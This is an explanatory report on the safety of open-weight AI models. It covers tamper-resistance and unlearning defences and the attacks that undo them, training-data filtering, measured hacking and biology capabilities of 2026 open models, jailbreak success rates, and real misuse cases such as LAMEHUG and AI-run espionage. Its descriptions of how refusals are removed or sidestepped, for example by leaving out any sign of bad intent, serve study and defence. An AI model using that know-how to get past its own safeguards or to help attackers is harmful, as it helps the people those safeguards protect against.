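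Developers can make refusals deeper, so that a model can still refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on artificial examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the original model continued it between 42% and 57% of the time. After the training, it did so less than 5% of the time, and its score for general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Newer methods also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and found that the model suppressed unsafe words 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety. The resulting model differs greatly from the base model throughout its answer to a harmful request, but only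 slightly on ordinary tasks.

Deeper refusals mainly help against people who can only send prompts. Qi and colleagues found that their improved model lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless examples but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful ones. They also designed a fine-tuning method that keeps the model's predictions for the first few words of an answer close to the original model's. This method cut the rate of harmful answers after an attack from 88.9% to 4.6%, but it only works if the developer controls the training, as when a company offers fine-tuning on its own servers. Someone with a downloaded copy can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

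### How researchers test durability

To measure tamper resistance, researchers attack the model and record how much effort it takes to bring the harmful behavior back. They usually count training steps, but they may also count examples, words of training text or computing time. They then check whether the model still works, since an attack that ruins its general ability is of little use.

A defence has to withstand the most effective attack, so testing it against a single method can easily overstate how durable it is. One method may need 5,000 training steps to restore dangerous behavior where another needs 50. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but when other researchers attacked the defences, the best result was resistance to only several hundred steps.

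Small changes to an attack can also reverse a result. Most tests cover fine-tuning and leave out other changes that can harm safety, such as compressing the model or merging it with another one. No standard set of tests exists, and Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contained no tampering tests. They knew of one exception, gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned for harmful purposes before release to see how dangerous it could become.

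*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest attacks, which fine-tuned models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The team found no earlier study of comparable models with attacks that long.

### Training a model to expect tampering

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is the best-known attempt to build durability into refusals. Its aim is a model that keeps refusing even after hostile fine-tuning. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the current weights, measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack will do less damage. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe the objective, which in simplified form is to minimize:

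harm(attack(*θ*)) + *λ* × damage(*θ*)

*θ* stands for the weights, and attack(*θ*) for the weights after a simulated attack. The harm term, averaged over many simulated attacks, is high when the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than refusals. The damage term is high when the defended model predicts ordinary text badly or processes it differently from the original model. *λ* sets how much ordinary ability counts relative to safety.

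TAR takes a lot of compute because it has to simulate an entire attack for every adjustment, and it prepares the model only for attacks like the simulated ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR as a comparison because earlier outside tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and harmed unrelated abilities.

A newer method, SEAM, sets a model's weights so that the changes that would make it better at giving harmful answers are as close as possible to the opposite of those that would make it better at giving ordinary ones. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to be harmful should then end up with one that is bad at everything.

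In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested both methods with two simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers before and after the more effective attack.

| Test set | Defence | No attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 26% |
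| AdvBench | Ordinary refusal training | 5% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusal training | 7% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection. TAR did better, but its HarmBench result is hard to interpret. Even without an attack, the model with TAR gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests, about four times the ordinary model's rate. Kuo and colleagues also give two different figures for TAR's rate after the same attack, 33% in one part of the paper and 77% in another. They counted an attack as successful if any one of many variations worked, which favors the attacker, although a patient attacker could also try many variations. Both defences generally made the model worse at following ordinary instructions.

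The attacks work because the model has usually picked up the relevant knowledge in pre-training, so the attacker only needs to get past the refusal. TAR and SEAM guard against the wrong thing because they were designed on the assumption that an attacker must train the model to do harm. Kuo and colleagues developed additional training to counter one of their own attacks, but it lowered success rates by only 10% to 20%.

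### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods for doing this. As a model processes text, its internal activity forms long lists of numbers, which can be treated as arrows pointing in some direction. Circuit breaking trains the model to keep these arrows unchanged on harmless text but turn them at right angles to their original direction on dangerous text. This is meant to scramble what the model learned about the dangerous subject.

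A variant adds latent adversarial training. An algorithm disturbs the model's internal activity in whatever way best provokes the unwanted answers, and the model learns not to give them anyway.

Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked well. On multiple-choice questions about sensitive biology, it suppressed knowledge slightly better than filtering the training data did. But its effect faded rapidly when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless text unrelated to biology. Such text should not have restored facts the model had lost, so circuit breaking had probably hidden much of the knowledge instead of removing it.

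Other unlearning methods have had similar trouble. According to Casper and colleagues, methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. The researchers also raise the possibility that some kinds of knowledge can't be deeply removed by any training after pre-training. Bengio and colleagues also find that unlearning has been hard to make robust, and note that it removes good uses of the knowledge as well as bad ones.

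### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to predict the next word, as usual, and changed only the choice of documents.

Their filter began with a list of terms associated with biological threats. Over 91% of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. The strict version removed the rest, 8.4% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage of training and restored the ones it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

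To test the models' knowledge, the researchers used a published set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they showed the model one answer at a time, so that it couldn't compare the options, and measured the probability it assigned to each.

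On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also resisted tampering better than the models with circuit breaking in all but one comparison, and kept doing so through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers. Harmless fine-tuning didn't increase their knowledge of threats. In summarizing the result, Bengio and colleagues call filtering ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training.

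The exception, an attack on the model's internal activity, worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but failed on the second, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacked models had become better at guessing from the options without learning any biology. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave stronger protection than either alone.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to mislead an attacker. This failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The invented documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

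These results are the strongest evidence so far that a safeguard can survive in an open-weight model, but they come from small models that O'Brien and colleagues didn't try to make competitive. The models had no chat training, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. Each hostile fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. A well-funded group could afford far more computing time and look for better training text. The earlier failures with toxicity and niche topics also suggest that filtering works poorly outside broad fields of science.

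### Is the resistance an artefact?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. They dispute the idea that a model with no information about a dangerous subject must be slow to learn it.

The argument starts from the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same behavior. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, gives the same output whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, because only their product matters.

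Although the two versions behave identically in use, they learn at different speeds. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. The effect of *a* depends on the size of *b*, and vice versa, so a small training step changes the product by an amount proportional to *a*² + *b*². That sum is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second, so the second learns roughly 50 times as fast.

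Rosati and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much one thing, such as a model's weights, reveals about another, such as a set of dangerous documents. Rewriting the weights in an equivalent form doesn't change this amount. An attacker can choose the equivalent form that learns fastest, so any guarantee based on information alone would have to hold for that form.

Filtering dangerous data out of training doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to learn a dangerous task later. In a mathematically sound example, Rosati and colleagues construct a tiny model that has never seen the dangerous data and whose output reveals nothing about the task, but which still learns the task perfectly in one training step.

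They then tested the idea on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. In the layers that relate words to one another, they multiplied some weights by a factor and divided others by the same factor, which left each model's answers unchanged. They fine-tuned the models on biology questions for 293 steps and held back 100 questions to test how well the models' learning generalized.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
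|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Before rescaling, the unfiltered model learned faster than the filtered one. After rescaling, the filtered model matched it on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model appeared more resistant than the original filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier findings are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning that they result from the particular weights chosen to represent the model.

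That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. On the held-back questions, which are the better test of knowledge, rescaling only cut the filtered model's disadvantage from about 15 percentage points to 6. With 100 questions and three runs per model, the remaining gap is uncertain. A more serious problem is that the table compares the faster form of the filtered model with the original form of the unfiltered one. By the paper's reasoning, an attacker would speed up both, and the unfiltered model might then pull ahead again.

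The test also lasted only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, and used about a thousand quiz questions instead of hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific text. A model can get better at a quiz by learning what the answers tend to look like, which was the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove from their own tests. The calculation of how rescaling changes learning applies to the simplest training algorithm, and others need a separate analysis.

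The original experiments therefore answer part of the criticism, because the advantage of filtering lasted through a much longer attack, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test rescaling the weights. They also hadn't claimed a guarantee. They called filtering "a promising layer of defense", and O'Brien and Casper later wrote that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Rosati and colleagues also qualify their result in their discussion, limiting it to what can be guaranteed and accepting that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack.

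Their criticism of unlearning is based on a similar experiment. They trained a very small model to sort news articles, then made it unlearn two of the categories, which cut its accuracy on those from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In one run, the model relearned the categories in 280 steps. After rescaling, which didn't change its answers, it took only 25.

To test filtering fairly, researchers would need to put both the filtered and the unfiltered model into their fastest forms, then attack each for thousands of steps. Until someone does this, a developer can reasonably expect filtering to make an attack harder, but can't reliably say how much harder.

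### What filtering costs, and what a document can restore

Filtering removes useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. The strict filter discarded 9.4% of the documents in the final stage of training and the milder one discarded 5.0%, so the classifier had labeled nearly half of the documents that the strict filter rejected as harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology, and only minor effects on general tests. They also tested the models on school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the material they had filtered. The results therefore give little evidence of how filtering affects the people most likely to miss that knowledge. The filter targeted modified viruses, for example, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy. A company that builds tools for vaccine researchers might find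 a filtered model close to useless without extra help.

Some of that help can come from documents supplied while the model is running. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary alongside the question. They could still read scientific text and draw an answer from it, so a laboratory could give a filtered model access to its own library.

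The provider of a closed model can give vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else. With open weights, an attacker can give the model the same papers. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using dangerous information supplied to them, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so a model that only repeats the paper adds little. A model that knew the field might add more, by recognizing which papers matter and how they fit together. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test on a large one.

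## How much danger does releasing a capable model add?

The most capable open-weight models of 2026 give attackers more help with hacking than they could previously get without a company monitoring their use. In government tests, these models matched closed models released only four to seven months earlier. There is less evidence that open-weight models would help someone make a biological weapon. Few recorded attacks involve open-weight models, although investigators are less likely to find out when an attacker uses one.

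### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. A model that explains how to pick a lock could help a burglar, but it adds little if any library has a book on the subject. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how. "Hacking" is too vague to study, but a criminal gang looking for flaws in hospital software is specific enough.
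2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how often such attackers succeed without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as security updates, police work and spam filters.
4. Look for evidence of added risk by comparing what attackers can do with the open model and without it.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, since people who disagree about a release often disagree about these.

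Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse skipped several of the steps needed to assess the added risk. The studies typically showed that a model would answer a dangerous question but didn't check whether people could find the same answer with a search engine. As of early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws.

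The fourth step depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose each new open model makes an attacker 10% more effective than the previous one did. Each release looks minor, but ten of them make the attacker about 2.6 times as effective. A developer that compares its model only with the last open release will miss this cumulative increase, while one that compares it with a world without AI will count help that attackers already have.

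### How far open models trail in hacking

Criminals and spies found software flaws, wrote programs to exploit them and moved through their victims' networks long before they had AI. They can also try to misuse closed models. Evidence that open models add risk therefore has to show that these models now do some of this work well enough to matter, and that attackers couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere.

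AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A technically trained beginner could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for at least ten years' experience in computer security. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

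AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the strongest closed models of its time.

AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker who wanted privacy would have to pay for suitable hardware instead.

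The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It warned that the four-month figure was not a prediction of whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

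The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, reached a similar estimate by a different method. It combines many test results into one ability score for each model, using a technique that psychologists developed for exams. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance *p* that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On CAISI's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that 50% to about 91%. To express the gap between an open-weight model and closed models in months, CAISI finds the closed model with the nearest score and compares release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking, a gap of four months, and with GPT-5.2 on general ability, a gap of six months.

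Measuring the gap in months can hide a large difference in skill. The table shows two of CAISI's tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and tries to turn each into a working exploit. The score is the share of milestones it reaches. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
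| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivaled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at about half the cost. CAISI's results don't support that comparison for hacking.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best closed models in July but did not close it. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, up slightly from its score in CAISI's evaluation two weeks earlier. The test's most serious outcome is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

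On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Four public closed models had already completed the same attack, including one that succeeded in six of ten attempts and another that succeeded in seven of ten.

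One private test gave a very different result. According to dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, then only a few months old, in the spring of 2026 at rediscovering and exploiting flaws that dualuse had already found. One of these flaws let an intruder take over accounts at a large American bank. The test is too narrow to overturn AISI's estimate, but an attacker needs a model that is good at one particular job, and the average gap may not apply to that job.

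### GLM-5.3 reaches the level of Mythos Preview

AISI's caution about the April jump was soon out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 after training it to find security flaws, and published the weights after a two-week delay. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5.

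Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected organizations. In late September it published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the open model could also build complete exploits without human help. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

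On 100 tasks from a second, internal test, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic also paired the model with a human expert. In one day, with less than an hour of the expert's attention, it found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

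Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it would gain if governments restricted open-weight releases or customers came to fear them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with leading hacking skills. OpenAI publishes some open-weight models but earns its money from closed ones.

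But two bodies that sell no competing model support the main claim. CAISI published an assessment on September 17, twelve days before Anthropic's, and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Blanco reports that CAISI placed the model about four months behind the best American models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

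Tests by the security company Irregular gave more mixed results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. No open model had done better in the company's tests, but GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it less reliable for attackers as well as ordinary users.

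Anthropic's comparison of safeguards calls for more caution than its results on ability. Its researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. But the 100% figure comes from a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, and the safeguards on any other open model would probably hold up little better. Blanco adds that the simulation never ran the model's code, so it measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether an attack would have worked.

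Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring apply only to Z.ai's own service.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Many of these tests compare models under conditions that the public never gets. CAISI's ability tests used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that kept their refusal training but had no system-level safeguards, such as filters. The joint test of Kimi K3 also ran the closed models without these safeguards. AISI's July comparison doesn't specify whether they were on. CAISI left them on when it tested the safeguards themselves.

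Testing a closed model with its filters off is the right way to find out what it can do, but it tends to understate how much an open release helps attackers, because people outside a trusted-access program can use only the filtered version. With its filters off, Opus 4.8 reached 38% of the milestones on ExploitBench, while the open model GLM-5.2 reached 21%. If the public version's filters stopped nine out of ten attempts, an attacker would reach only about 4% with Opus, and GLM-5.2 would be far more useful. If the filters stopped only half, the attacker would reach 19% with Opus, and GLM-5.2 would add very little.

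How much danger an open model adds is uncertain and depends partly on how well closed models resist misuse, which varies between companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. But another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An open model gives less extra help to an attacker who can use one of those instead.

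CAISI's safeguard tests help explain why GLM-5.2 refused nothing for SaferAI. When CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious requests, the model refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-building tasks without an obvious criminal motive. GLM-5.2 worked through up to 300 messages per task and never refused. Professional security testers also ask for exploits, so a model trained to refuse requests that show bad intentions will often help a thief who doesn't mention them.

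### Biology

The biological threat that worries governments most is a person or small group using a model to make and spread a dangerous pathogen. The existing risk is low, but an attack could be catastrophic. Much of the relevant information is already in scientific papers, so a model adds danger mainly if it helps people find, understand and apply information they couldn't have used alone. Attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. A test that shows only that a model will discuss viruses therefore doesn't establish that the model adds danger.

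OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risk of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-funded attacker. They trained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to making biological threats, with access to the web, and separately at hacking contests. The altered model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for "High" risk in both areas. The altered gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

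OpenAI took this result as support for releasing the model. The company was judging its own product, but few developers have published a test this demanding. The test also directly addresses the fourth step of the marginal-risk framework by comparing the altered model with existing ones. The result applies only to gpt-oss and the tools of 2025, and attackers may find better ways to use the model.

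The models of 2026 are stronger, and the published tests of their biological risk are less informative. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, and reported that it refused none of the tasks, including those with both peaceful and harmful uses. When CAISI gave models a private set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did.

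CAISI's graders checked whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed recipe that couldn't work would score as badly as one that could. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so prompts that get past a refusal can also make the answers less useful. The results show that GLM-5.2 has weaker biology safeguards than its American competitors, but not how much its answers would help someone do harm.

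The best evidence on that question comes from a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for real laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Because both groups could look up public information, the comparison measures marginal risk directly.

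The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Only about five people in each group finished, and even ten in the AI group wouldn't have made the difference significant. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

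Both findings concern beginners and the models of mid-2025. Trained biologists might get more from a model because they could spot its mistakes and already have the manual skills. Newer models may also give better instruction. For now, the case that open release adds a serious biological danger rests on the growing knowledge contained in models and the scale of a possible disaster, not on a demonstration that models help anyone succeed in a laboratory.

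### Recorded attacks

If open models were already a major help to attackers, investigations of real attacks should have turned up some evidence of it, but so far there isn't much. Blanco reports an analysis by Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert also pointed out that most known AI-assisted attacks have been publicly linked to closed models.

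In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported that attackers had emailed malware called LAMEHUG to Ukrainian government bodies. The malware used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder, running on Hugging Face's servers, to write commands, which it then ran to collect information and documents from the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group.

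The case shows that state-backed hackers have used an open-weight model in a real operation. But it's poor evidence of marginal risk, because a competent programmer could have written such simple commands in advance. The attackers also used a hosted copy, so Hugging Face could block them. They gave up privacy, the main advantage that open weights offer a criminal.

A second case turned out to be academic research. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) to use AI. The program ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as a prototype. The prototype showed that someone could use a small open model for ransomware within weeks of the model's release, but no criminal is known to have used PromptLock.

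The best-documented campaigns of AI misuse used Anthropic's products. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, mentions two that Anthropic itself described, an extortion scheme and an espionage operation in which AI agents did much of the work. Saxe expects criminals to run similar teams of agents on private copies of open models. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a model that helps moderately with many tasks could change it more than one that excels at finding security flaws.

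The public record shows more attacks with closed models than with open ones, perhaps partly because developers can monitor closed models but not downloaded copies. If attackers used both kinds equally often, but investigators identified the model in 50% of attacks with closed models and only 5% of attacks with open ones, the record would show ten attacks with closed models for every one with an open model.

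Those percentages are invented. Even if no one could identify the model behind a wave of attacks, the attacks should still show up as more break-ins or larger losses, so the absence of a known disaster is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But a month or two is a short time to judge, because criminals need time to build a new model into their tools and victims often discover break-ins late.

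### What is a delay worth?

The strongest reply to concerns about open release is that releasing a model adds little danger. Attackers already misuse closed models, and any ability a closed model has will soon appear in an open one. Competitors can speed this up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign companies of distilling American models without permission. Those who make this reply conclude that a developer that withholds its weights loses customers without stopping the ability from spreading.

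4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarizes Lambert's practical objection that downloading a large model doesn't give an attacker the computing power and software needed to use it well. Attackers who instead rent access to the model leave traces with a hosting company, much as users of a closed model do. But the objection is weak when the attacker is well funded or the model is small.

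The point about closed models is correct but incomplete, because their developers can respond to misuse and make it harder over time, while the protections on a published model can only get weaker.

The claim that the ability spreads anyway is harder to answer, and the answer depends on how long withholding a model delays that spread. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and Moonshot planned to publish the stronger Kimi K3 by July 27. If Z.ai had kept its weights private, attackers would have waited about six weeks for something better. GLM-5.3 followed K3 about a month later. One developer acting alone can therefore delay attackers by only a few weeks, unless its model is well ahead of all other open models. If every developer withheld models at the level of Mythos Preview, the delay could last much longer.

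Even a short delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing flaws. Anthropic reports that organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models of similar ability became widely available. Those flaws still have to be fixed, and a fix protects only the people who install it. If defenders fix a share *r* of the remaining flaws each month, the share still unfixed after *d* months is (1 − *r*)^*d*. The table uses two invented values of *r*.

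| Flaws fixed each month | Still open after six weeks | Still open after four months | Still open after seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 41% | 21% |
| 5% | 93% | 81% | 70% |

A delay of four months would more than halve the exposure of an organization that updates quickly, but would reduce a slow one's exposure much less. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly argues in The Next Web's article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. GLM-5.3 also makes slow updates more dangerous. According to Blanco, Anthropic spent $20.40 to turn one publicly known flaw into a working exploit.

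The calculation leaves out new flaws, which programmers add all the time, and it assumes that defenders can use the stronger closed models while they wait. Many small organizations can't. For biology, a delay of a few months would help less, because new vaccines and rules for screening DNA orders can take years. A developer worried about biological misuse would have to withhold a model, or the dangerous part of its knowledge, for much longer than one that wants to give software companies time to prepare.

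## What does open release give in return?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it privately, keep it for as long as they like and adapt it to their own work. Outside researchers can also examine how it works, and much of what they know about the weaknesses of safety training comes from open models. It's harder to show how much open release lowers costs or spreads power. Existing open models already provide many of these benefits, so the case for releasing a more capable one depends on what it would add.

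### Privacy, cost and control

A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to a provider. This privacy can matter even more to individuals. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident who uses AI to plan a protest. If she uses a closed service, its provider can read her requests and a government may demand them. Closed services also usually require a bank card, which excludes many people under authoritarian governments. Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants activists need. A private model also gives little protection to someone whose laptop the police seize.

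Users who have downloaded a model's weights can keep running it even if others decide to withdraw it. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block distribution of two closed Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). No government could recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model in that way, even if the model proved dangerous.

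Whether a company saves money by running an open-weight model itself depends on how much it uses the model. Suppose a machine that can run the model rents for $2 an hour and a closed service charges $3 per million tokens. The machine costs $1,440 for a 30-day month even when it's idle, so it is cheaper only if the company processes more than 480 million tokens a month. These prices are invented, and the comparison leaves out pay for the staff who maintain the machine.

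A company can also rent an open model from a host, and competition between hosts should push prices down. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, argues that this has hardly happened yet because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much computing capacity that hosts struggle to get enough chips and have little reason to undercut one another.

Estimates for whole economies are even weaker. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models. They point instead to an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. The comparison is loose because most software costs little to run, while a large model needs expensive hardware for every answer.

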